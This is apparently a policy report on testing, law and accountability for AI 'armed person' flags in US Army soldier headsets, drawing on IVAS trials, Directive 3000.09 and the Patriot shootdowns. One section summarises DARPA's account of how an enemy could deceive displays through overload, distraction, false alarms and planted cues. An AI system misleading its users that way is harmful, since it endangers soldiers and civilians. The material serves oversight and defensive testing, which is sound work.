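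The Army replied that this sum was a ten-year contract ceiling that included possible sales to other services and foreign militaries. It also argued that acceptance is subjective and changes with fatigue, weather and familiarity. Soldiers, it said, had been slow to accept night-vision goggles and machine guns. The auditors responded that each programme could still set a suitable threshold.

The Army needed a threshold, but an opinion survey is a weak basis for one because people can like an aid that makes them perform worse. Testers could instead record how long soldiers wear the display during a mission when they are free to remove it. Soldiers may still wear a harmful display, so testers would have to use this measure alongside the performance requirements.

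In DOT&E's public accounts, the closest thing to a machine flag is "person of interest identification" in the second 2019 trial. DOT&E reported that Special Forces soldiers and Army Rangers responded favourably to it, but the account doesn't explain how it worked or how often it was wrong. "Rapid target acquisition", which appears throughout the IVAS reports, means showing the rifle sight's picture in the headset, not aided target recognition. The restricted report on the 2020 trial assessed whether units could distinguish enemies from friendly forces. None of the public accounts describes a trial in which testers planted wrong flags, counted unmarked threats or let soldiers contest a label.

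The Army already had much of what such a trial needs. In the second 2019 trial, squads repeatedly cleared a building containing virtual enemies, civilians and hostages in different arrangements, and the system recorded their shots. Adding correct and incorrect flags to those scenes would have safely tested how soldiers responded to them.

### Lost links, old data and misplaced marks

A display that passes tests with a good connection may still fail on patrol. After the first IVAS trial, DOT&E advised the Army to test the headset with permissive, contested and jammed communications. Testers could cut the link without warning and measure how long soldiers take to notice, then restore it and check that flags the soldiers rejected do not return.

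Security software can also remove information when responding to a suspected attack. In the 2026 exercise at Fort Irwin, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application of the Army's new command platform and automatically isolated it, according to Axios. If that application supplied friendly positions to a headset, isolating it could leave a squad without them. A trial should include this case, because it could occur even when the security software works as designed.

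To test the effect of old data, testers could delay a teammate's reported position by 10, 30 or 60 seconds. After a minute at walking pace, he could be 90 metres from his marker. Testers could count how often soldiers aim at him because his marker is somewhere else. Running the test with and without each marker's age on the display would show whether that information helps.

Misplaced marks have several causes. In the second 2019 trial, errors in the commercial GPS receiver sometimes gave soldiers wrong positions, and images from the thermal sensor lagged behind their movements. If a soldier turns his head at 60 degrees per second, even a 50-millisecond lag puts a mark three degrees off, or about 10 metres at a range of 200 metres. Firing also sometimes made the screen go blank or freeze, so tests should include flags that appear while soldiers are shooting.

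Graybeal and colleagues found that roughly placed cues still helped soldiers find a gunman they knew was there. A field trial should repeat the test in crowds where nobody is armed, since a misplaced cue may do more harm there.

### Deception and DARPA's programme

An enemy can damage the display or use it to mislead the soldier. *Intrinsic Cognitive Security*, from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, describes how an attacker might overload a display with information, distract its user or provoke so many false alarms that he stops trusting it. Some of these attacks use objects in the real world, so a secure network alone would not prevent them.

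The agency's call for proposals, DARPA's *Intrinsic Cognitive Security (ICS)* (2023), groups the possible harms into five categories:

- **Physiology:** the display makes the user ill.
- **Perception:** the user misjudges what is there or where he is.
- **Attention:** unimportant information distracts him at a critical moment.
- **Confidence:** he comes to doubt the display or the real world.
- **Status:** an enemy obtains data about him, such as his location or the size of his pupils.

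DARPA wants researchers to apply formal methods, which use mathematical proof to guarantee how a computer system will behave. For example, a model might estimate how likely people are to feel sick at different amounts of display lag. Engineers could then prove that a system keeps the lag low enough to protect most users. Such a guarantee depends on how accurately the model describes human behaviour, and DARPA accepts that some guarantees will only be probabilistic, since people can get distracted whatever the display does. A team from a different organisation must check the models and proofs. This would be a sensible rule for testing threat flags too.

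In June and July 2024, DARPA awarded contracts worth about $20.7 million in total to SRI International, Systems and Technology Research and Apogee Research, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers pick three for cyber security protection for mixed reality systems*. The programme has two 18-month phases. If it is on schedule, it is now in the second, where researchers build prototypes from commercial equipment to test whether the guarantees are useful. DARPA expects these to be early demonstrations rather than finished military products.

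Published evidence on deliberate attacks is limited. DARPA says that researchers in virtual settings have manipulated users' emotions, made them sick or confused, and reduced their trust in equipment. George Washington University's *Enhancing the Security of Mixed Reality Technologies* (2024) notes that few models predict how such attacks affect people's behaviour and trust. In the toy-block search, which tested accidental errors, wrong arrows misled most people. An attacker who could place such arrows might mislead soldiers in the same way.

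The 3/n rule gives little protection against deception. It holds only if the trials are a fair sample of what soldiers will meet, but an enemy looks for cases where the display fails and repeats them. Testers therefore need an opposing team that can study the display and change its methods during the trial. They should report how much time and access that team needed before it could reliably mislead a squad.

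### Current test rules and a smaller test office

The 2024 manual requires independent test data that the developers never see, including conditions unlike those in the training data. Testers have to try to deceive the software or corrupt its data. They also have to support monitoring after the system enters service and a way to return it to an earlier version or a safer mode. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers earlier testing, during development.

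The manual does not apply to generative AI, which leaves a large gap for the next generation of headsets. It would not cover the spoken assistant that Anduril plans to build on a language model, although it would generally cover the detector behind an "armed person" flag. The rules may also change soon, because DOT&E said in its March 2026 annual report that it would work with other offices to re-examine and overhaul test policy, guidance and manuals.

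DOT&E now has fewer people to apply these rules. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, some outside their expertise. They feared that weapons would reach soldiers with undocumented operational shortfalls.

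| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Of these, posts for land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |

The totals come from adding up the posts in GAO's table. The office also cut its oversight list from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025.

SBMC could be especially exposed to gaps in testing and oversight. According to DOT&E, the Army was due to put it on the "middle tier" pathway, a faster route for developing prototypes, in December 2025. Staff told the auditors that the services could use this pathway to avoid some operational tests. In February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, according to an August letter from members of Congress (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). DOT&E has said it will cover SBMC in future annual reports, which suggests it intends to keep monitoring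 the programme.

However, the public may not see those reports. The letter says that by 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. The annual reports contain most of the public evidence that soldiers fought worse with IVAS than with their existing equipment.

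## Policy, law and responsibility for flagged decisions

How thoroughly the US Army has to test, explain and legally review a headset depends partly on whether it counts as part of a weapon system. The main US rules are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. A display that labels a man "armed person" but cannot fire is near the boundary of what counts as a weapon system.

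### Is the display part of a weapon system?

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Under the directive's definition, software in a semi-autonomous system may perform functions that include identifying potential targets, cueing them to operators and "prioritizing selected targets".

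A headset that flags people does at least two of these things. But that doesn't necessarily make it a weapon system, because the list only describes what a weapon system may do. The directive relies on the department's dictionary for the term, which is defined there roughly as a weapon plus the related equipment and people it needs to be self-sufficient. A rifle works without a headset, so a programme office could argue that the headset is a separate information tool.

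Precedent favours treating a display that cues and ranks targets as part of a weapon system, even if a soldier decides whether to fire. A 2021 report by CNAS, a Washington think tank, describes how the US military gradually built cueing and target ranking into the combat systems of ships, aircraft and ground vehicles. Few people would call a warship's fire-control computer an information tool just because a sailor presses the button.

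The answer probably depends on what the headset connects to. The classifications below are interpretations of the text, since the Army does not appear to have published one for SBMC.

| Version of the headset | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shows maps and friendly positions | Not a weapon system | It plays no part in choosing or engaging a target |
| Flags people and shows the rifle sight's picture | Arguably part of a semi-autonomous weapon system | It cues targets, and the soldier aims with it |
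| Sends a flagged location to artillery or an armed drone | Probably part of a semi-autonomous weapon system | The soldier's choice of target reaches the weapon through it |
| Lets a soldier order a drone to attack anyone flagged as armed | Part of an autonomous weapon system | The software, not the soldier, picks each person |

The last row follows from a definition added in 2023. A "specific target group" has to be a particular group, such as one formation of tanks, not a general class of targets. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, calls this the most significant clarification in the new version (Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*). A soldier who approves strikes on "armed persons" has approved a class, so he has not selected a target in the directive's sense.

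The directive's strictest step requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous systems are exempt, but the programme must document why. They also still need realistic testing, trained operators, an understandable interface and a legal review. These duties apply whichever purchasing route the Army uses, and "fielding" includes prototypes in operational use, so SBMC would still have to meet them under the faster "middle tier" route.

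Calling the headset an information tool would remove all of these duties, at least under this directive, which gives a programme in a hurry a reason to do so. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* identifies a wider problem, which is that the policy still centres on the weapon system, although AI already advises on steps that come before anyone aims a weapon and future autonomy may lie in a network of connected platforms. An approving official can avoid a dispute over how to classify the headset by applying the semi-autonomous rules to any function that labels people and exempting maps and friendly positions.

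### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define the phrase. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment varies with the setting.

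Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that US policy does not require a human in the loop. The directive's text supports Horowitz because it sets out how officials can approve weapons that select and engage targets without further human action.

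For the interface itself, the directive is more concrete:

- Trained operators must readily understand it, including which actions are theirs and which are the system's. On a headset, a mark placed by software should look different from one placed by a teammate.
- It must give transparent feedback on the system's status, so a lost connection or a blocked sensor should be visible.
- It must offer clear procedures for switching functions on and off. One press for clear view would probably qualify.
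- Relevant personnel must be able to understand and audit the technology and its data. For a flag, this means tracing it to an image, a score and a software version.

A headset could meet all four and still leave the soldier unable to reject one flag, see the unlabelled image or correct what other squads see. The directive also sets no minimum time for judgement. Scharre notes that the 2023 version softened the testing standard, from measures that "ensure" proper functioning to ones that "provide sufficient confidence" in it. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", but gives no figure. Someone in the programme has to choose one, and that choice matters more than the phrase about human judgement.

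### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year afterwards. The memorandum presses agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers", but also requires AI to be reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A soldier contesting a flag would need much the same ability, though the memorandum does not apply the definition to soldiers specifically.

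The deadline passed on 3 September. As of 8 December 2026, no public copy or announcement of the new directive could be found, so it is not known what the revision says or whether the Pentagon has issued it internally. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a 2 December article on the planned command, does not mention a new directive either. The 2023 text is the latest public version, and anyone writing a contract now should allow for its replacement.

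A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with six questions (Gallego, 2026). He first asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". That wording would cover a headset however the Army classifies it. Gallego also asked how the department would stop adversaries from manipulating systems to cause friendly fire or civilian harm, and which staff were working on civilian harm from decision-support systems. He requested answers by 26 June. NOTUS reported that, about a week after sending the letter, he had received no reply, and no later reply appears to be public.

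Congress has considered writing some of these rules into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft of the 2027 defence bill. The draft would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the system, and a fail-safe return to manual control. Systems would have to record "target selection data and logic", and the Pentagon would have to maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A separate provision would require the Pentagon to assess whether AI erodes essential fighting skills, which could produce the missing evidence on deskilling among soldiers. The House committee's version was thinner and left more to the Pentagon.

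The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December, but its announcement does not list which AI rules remain. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two chambers still disagree on parts of the bill. Officials should therefore treat the Senate committee's record-keeping rules as a model rather than law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) adds a section relevant to the testing problem, on the availability of the operational test office's annual reports, which the Pentagon had taken offline.

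Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), from a state-supported Russian news site, summarises a Bloomberg report that revised US targeting doctrine gives AI a larger part in choosing targets. A second-hand summary from that outlet is weak evidence, and it can't show what the doctrine permits a squad to do with a flag.

### What the law of war requires of someone who sees a flag

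Policy can change in 90 days, but the law of war changes slowly. Its most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United Kingdom has joined it, but the United States has not. The United States does accept many of the same rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

Soldiers must distinguish between fighters and civilians and may attack civilians only while they take a direct part in hostilities. An "armed person" flag doesn't establish whether someone is a fighter or is taking part in hostilities. In a hypothetical village where half the people with guns are police officers or householders guarding their property, a detector that is right about someone being armed in 49% of its flags would mark a fighter in only about one flag in four.

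The protocol requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian when there is doubt about whether they are one. States disagree about how much doubt it takes. When Britain joined, it declared that the rule applies only to substantial doubt that remains after an assessment, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect his own troops. The first edition of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, in 2015, rejected any legal presumption of civilian status under customary law. But a 2023 revision instructs personnel to presume that people are protected unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise.

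None of these versions includes a percentage, and a court would probably refuse to set one. But a flag that is wrong about half the time cannot reasonably remove doubt by itself, though a muzzle flash from the same window might. American rules of engagement also allow soldiers to fire in self-defence against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A flag could do the most damage here, because a frightened soldier may treat the red outline as a demonstration of that intent. A standing order against firing on a flag alone should say that it also applies to self-defence.

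Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected. Many states interpret "feasible" as practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones, so controls that make checking easier can raise the standard soldiers are held to. If a soldier behind a wall can see the unlabelled image in three seconds, looking at it is feasible, and relying on the display's label alone is harder to excuse. Looking may not be feasible for a soldier in the open with rounds landing nearby. A commander who receives a soldier's objection to a planned strike also has new information, and may have a duty to suspend the strike while someone checks the objection.

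Finally, parties to the protocol must review the legality of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" before adopting it. This is broader than the American category of weapon system and could include a display that changes how squads choose targets. The United States does legal reviews as a matter of its own policy, and Directive 3000.09 requires them for semi-autonomous weapon systems and modifications to them. Officials should therefore ask whether each new version of a detector needs another review, since a review of a detector that wrongly flags 1% of unarmed people is little guide to the legality of one that wrongly flags 5%.

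### British, Red Cross and UN positions

The UK Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, issued in November 2024, covers AI across defence, whether or not it is in a weapon. It puts into practice five principles from 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Under the responsibility principle, people must establish clearly who is responsible for a system and how they exercise control throughout its life. Defence organisations must also appoint senior officers for responsible AI. For a headset, this is a better starting point than the American rules because nobody has to decide first whether a red outline on the display is part of a rifle. However, it is less specific about weapons, and "understanding" can be interpreted as loosely as "appropriate".

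Since 2021 the ICRC has asked states to ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people. It has also asked them to limit what other autonomous weapons can target and where and for how long they can be used, and to require human supervision. The proposed bans would not cover a headset whose wearer fires the rifle, but the ICRC's broader call for human judgement still applies to it.

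UN talks offer less guidance. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2013, and a formal group of experts was still negotiating draft text in 2025. That draft concerned systems that can select and engage targets without human intervention, so it would not cover a display that only cues. Just Security noted in July 2026 that states had not met the UN's goal of a binding treaty by 2026, partly because they could not agree on definitions. Human Rights Watch (2023) also supports a treaty, and wants the Pentagon to make its weapon reviews transparent and limit waivers. Even if states agree on such a treaty, national rules and the existing law of war would probably still govern the wrong flag in the village.

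### One wrongful shooting

Suppose the operator in the village is behind a wall 200 metres from the house. Nobody has fired all day. The software gives the man at the window a score of 0.55, just above the threshold, and the lens shows "armed person". The operator fires 1.9 seconds later and kills the man, who was carrying a curtain rail. A teammate closer to the house had rejected the same flag 12 seconds before the shot, but the operator's headset had lost its connection and never received the correction.

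| Person | What they controlled | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier | Whether to fire, keep looking or stay behind the wall | A recording of the view through the lens, times of the flag and the shot, buttons pressed, radio traffic |
| Commander | The sensitivity setting, orders about flags, the briefing on who carries guns locally | The history of settings, written orders, briefing notes, earlier complaints about false alarms |
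| Approving official | Which functions entered service, and with what error rates and training | Trial results, the signed approval and its reasons, any waiver |
| Manufacturer | The detector, the default threshold, how a lost connection appears, what it told the Army | Software versions, internal tests, known faults, warnings sent |

Courts judge a soldier on the information he had at the time, so investigators need to see what his lens showed. Clear drone footage of a curtain rail would make him look more careless than he was. Deliberately killing a civilian is a war crime, while an honest mistake generally isn't, though his own army can punish negligence. Here he had cover, no incoming fire and time to look again. If his orders were never to fire on a flag alone, much of the fault is his. He couldn't have known that the teammate had rejected the flag, or that the connection was lost if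 his display didn't show it.

Responsibility could shift to others even if the soldier acted in exactly the same way. The commander might have left the display on "recent contact" for two weeks without any contact. The manufacturer might have sent an update that raised the share of unarmed people wrongly flagged from 1% to 5%, so that only 16% of flags were right, and described it as a routine improvement. Or an official might have approved the function even though a trial had shown soldiers firing at wrongly flagged people far more often than at the same people without flags.

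Command responsibility makes superiors answerable for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. If the soldier's honest mistake was not a crime, the commander may have no crime to answer for, even if the setting made the mistake likely. Just Security describes a similar uncertainty about a drone swarm sent after a formation of tanks that scatters before the swarm arrives. If the swarm then attacks unlawfully, it is unclear how the commander who approved the original target would be held responsible.

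Manufacturers are well protected in the United States. Under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a contractor generally avoids liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not. Relatives of people killed on the airliner that USS Vincennes shot down sued the government and companies that had built the ship's combat system, but a federal appeals court rejected the case in 1992. The United States later paid the families compensation as part of a settlement with Iran, without admitting liability. A headset manufacturer is more likely to be held responsible for a bad flag through its contract than through a lawsuit.

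### Does human approval settle responsibility?

A Pentagon official told NOTUS that the operator and the chain of command, rather than the software, are responsible for using AI lawfully. There is a good case for this. Nobody can punish software, and a soldier who could blame the display would have less reason to check the hands of a person it flagged. A clear rule also stops a commander from ordering a strike and then blaming the machine's recommendation. Spreading blame across a dozen engineers and officials could easily end with nobody accepting any.

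Critics reply that approval can be too cursory to count as a decision. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and campaigner against autonomous weapons, told Army Technology that the power to veto a robot weapon's targets is not meaningful human control. He thinks a person must deliberate on whether each target is legitimate before firing. That standard was meant for weapons that choose targets, and it would rule out much ordinary combat if applied literally to a soldier under fire. But his objection to the veto also applies to a headquarters that spends six minutes approving each flagged person on a list. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has called the person who takes the blame for such a system a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

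The Pentagon's answer leaves out what the official who accepts a display can foresee and prevent. Suppose the display makes soldiers one percentage point more likely to fire at a wrongly flagged person. With about ten wrong flags per patrol, as in the earlier example, that means about 100 additional shootings over 1,000 patrols. No soldier could foresee which flags would lead to those shootings, but the official could foresee roughly how many there would be and was the only person able to prevent most of them with one decision.

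Human approval therefore establishes who decided to fire, but not who made a wrong decision likely. Finding the official at fault doesn't reduce the soldier's duty to look. The Pentagon's phrase "chain of command" could be read to include the official, but naming the official in the approval document would be safer. Whether the soldier should bear most of the blame in a particular case depends on whether he had time, evidence and a working control. An investigation can establish this only if the system recorded all three.

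### What to put in the contract and the approval

The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects the principles in the June memorandum to become contract requirements. One principle requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Contracts should define "material modification" to include any update to a threshold that changes whom the display marks.

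The requirements below draw on the directive, the Senate committee's draft and the shooting above. The numbers are illustrative.

| Requirement | What the Army should receive or check |
|---|---|
| State what each function may be used for | A signed list; "armed person" labels need their own approval |
| Apply semi-autonomous weapon rules to any label on a person | A written classification and legal review, even if the programme considers the headset an information tool |
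| Disclose error rates by place, range and light | Results on test data that the manufacturer has never seen |
| Report known faults | A warning within 72 hours, including faults found by other customers |
| Control every change | No new detector, threshold or label without Army approval, a repeat test and a way back to the old version |
| Show lost connections and old data | A demonstration with the link cut |
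| Let soldiers reject a flag and see that the rejection arrived | Trial results, with the time each correction took |
| Keep records the Army can read without the manufacturer | Export in an open format, with software version and clock time |
| Name who accepted the remaining risk | One official's signature, the expected number of wrong shootings and the reasons for accepting it |

The second-to-last row needs the most detail, because a manufacturer that controls the only readable copy of the log also controls much of the investigation. For each flag, the record should hold the image, the score, the threshold, the model version, what appeared on the lens, everyone who received the flag, and any response. It should also show what the soldier could not see, such as a correction delayed by a broken connection. A log of network messages alone would wrongly suggest that the operator in the village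 had received the correction.

Video of a full four-hour patrol at five megabits a second takes up about nine gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card, so storage is not a good reason to keep less. Keeping only ten seconds around each of 59 flags would take about 0.4 gigabytes, but clips triggered by flags would never contain an armed man the software missed.

The stronger objections concern who might use the recording. An enemy who captures a headset could learn the squad's routes and habits, so the card needs encryption and a way to erase it remotely, or at least automatically. Soldiers may also avoid the reject button if they expect a prosecutor to count every press. The Army could reduce that fear by stating before the first patrol who may see the records, for what purpose and for how long. It could also help by keeping its own approvals and the manufacturer's test results for as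 long as it keeps the soldier's video.

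## Training soldiers and investigating errors in use

A contract can require a manufacturer to disclose how often its detector is wrong, but soldiers on patrol benefit only if they know those figures and have practised with a display that makes mistakes. Their unit is responsible for this training.

### What a unit should practise

The first briefing should show soldiers real mistakes. A squad that has watched the software label a rake and a curtain rail "armed person" knows what to check. Hearing that the detector is "95% accurate" would not teach them this. Soldiers also need to know what the sensors cannot detect, such as a man behind closed glass, and roughly what share of flags will be correct where they are deploying. An hour of trying to fool the detector with household objects would probably teach them more than slides.

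Units need to plant wrong flags for training as well as for measurement. In an ordinary exercise where 5% of flags are wrong, a soldier who sees 20 flags has a 36% chance of seeing no errors.

Two laboratory experiments, neither with soldiers, suggest that planting errors in training helps, but only to a limited extent. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. People who had seen rare failures of the aid during training checked its advice more thoroughly than the others. But checking remained incomplete, and those who followed wrong advice tended to have checked least.

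In *Experience of automation failures in training*, Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a similar simulation. The automatic system was fully reliable for one group, sometimes misdiagnosed faults for another, and sometimes missed faults for the rest. In a three-hour test a week later, everyone encountered both kinds of failure. People who had trained with missed faults were very likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. The groups trusted the system to different degrees after training, but these differences disappeared during the test.

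For a headset, this suggests planting every kind of error in training, including wrong labels, unmarked gunmen, misplaced outlines and outdated positions, because practice with one kind may not protect against another. It also suggests repeating the training, though any interval is a guess because neither experiment followed people for longer than a week. A unit could start with monthly sessions and adjust the interval according to how many planted errors its soldiers catch.

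Planting too many errors could teach soldiers to reject every flag, so instructors should also count the correct flags that soldiers reject. They should tell soldiers beforehand that some flags will be wrong, and show them afterwards which ones. Planted flags need a permanent "exercise" tag, and someone has to confirm before the next real patrol that the system has deleted these flags.

Soldiers should regularly do whole exercises without the display, and instructors should sometimes switch it off halfway through other exercises. Otherwise, soldiers may lose skill by relying on it, as doctors in Poland seemed to after using AI in colonoscopies.

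The squad also has to agree who may overrule whom, then rehearse using those rules over a bad radio link. Each person should know from memory who can reject a flag for everyone, who can keep a disputed flag, and who can release a hold on a strike.

After each exercise, the unit should review the contested flags and some that nobody contested. In the earlier example, soldiers rejected about 46 of 100 flags and accepted the other 54, about 10 of which were wrong. A review of only the contested flags would miss these 10. Checking 10 of the accepted flags at random would find about two of them.

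### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot missile system shows what can happen when crews train to trust a machine. Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles, but it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar.

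In March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the classification criteria were broad because they covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The battery's crew saw a symbol for a missile heading towards them and had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They had a limited picture of the airspace because the battery's own communications equipment had not arrived. The inquiry found that their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

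Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, apparently to get a second look before firing. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes how this precaution failed in April. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile but found a US Navy F-18 instead, and the pilot was killed. *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, published by Arms Control Wonk, names him as Lieutenant Nathan White.

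Hawley doubts that the crew knew they had fired at an aircraft. Neither Hawley nor the public summary of the Pentagon's review gives how much time the crew had. An Army general later described the job in general as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because it judged there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this judgement relied on hindsight, and that crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do.

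The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, considered Patriot a substantial success against missiles but identified three shortfalls behind its attacks on friendly aircraft:

- The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it already had in many exercises.
- Air defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone".
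- Patriot's software, displays and largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, while its operators had learned to trust the software.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles and wrongly engaged coalition aircraft twice. The two errors were only one per 20,500 sorties but 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements, which is another example of the base-rate problem. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

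Hawley puts more weight on how the Army prepared its crews. Patriot entered service with guidance not to use its automatic mode, which came from a system designed for nuclear war. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army relied on that mode while cutting training and using less experienced crews. Training rewarded "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley concludes that a system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

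Hawley had warned about this in an unpublished 1992 paper, so in giving this account he is also defending his own record. The board independently reached a finding about trust that supports him, although it cautioned that the data were often too limited to establish exact causes. *Machine Failing* (2024) places more responsibility on how the military buys systems and develops software. These explanations are compatible, since the faulty identification equipment needed repair and crews also needed training to doubt a false track.

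The Army later added similar incidents to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that crews changed jobs before becoming proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

### Which lessons apply to a headset

The clearest lesson is that hidden modes can give a command an effect the user doesn't intend. The officer used "ready" to mean "prepare", but the machine processed it as the command to fire. Similarly, a soldier could say "hold" to stop a drone's attack while the software only freezes the picture. Each command should name its effect, and the display should state the result, such as "Drone attack stopped".

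Patriot's problems with broad categories and missing information also apply to soldiers' displays. A detector trained on weapons and tools from around the world may work poorly in a particular village, just as Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles worked poorly in Iraq. Like Patriot crews, soldiers need practice at recognising false alarms when they cannot reach anyone else. Hawley recommends giving trainees repeated "tough cases" so that they learn when to trust the machine, and this training would also suit infantry.

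The comparison with Patriot does not extend to firing. In automatic mode, Patriot launched unless its crew intervened, whereas a rifle fires only when the soldier pulls the trigger. A soldier can also look at the man in the window, while the Patriot crew depended on radar symbols. The argument for automatic fire is much stronger against a salvo of ballistic missiles, where people may be unable to keep up, than against a person in a street.

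Boredom may also be less of a problem for a soldier wearing a headset than for a Patriot crew. If he sees a flag every few minutes, he is more likely to tire of false alarms. He may be running or under fire, which makes questioning the machine harder than it was for a crew at a console. Patriot is therefore good evidence about training, modes and communications, but we can't use it to predict how often a soldier will shoot because of a wrong flag.

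### The Minab school strike

A 2026 strike in Iran raised the separate problem of old information in a targeting process that used AI. The case involved headquarters software rather than soldiers' displays.

On 28 February, a missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in south-eastern Iran. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the US-Israeli war on Iran. The death toll is uncertain, with *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*, from Senator Kelly's office, giving at least 168, mostly children, and *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on civilian harm war in Iran* (2026), from Senator Luján's office, giving 175 children and teachers.

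US forces used AI in the Iran war. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said AI tools had cut some work from hours or days to seconds, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). He also said humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

Common Dreams relays a New York Times report that Pentagon investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible for the strike on the school and blamed a targeting mistake. US forces were attacking an adjacent base, to which the school building had once been linked. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes reports, based on US officials, that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

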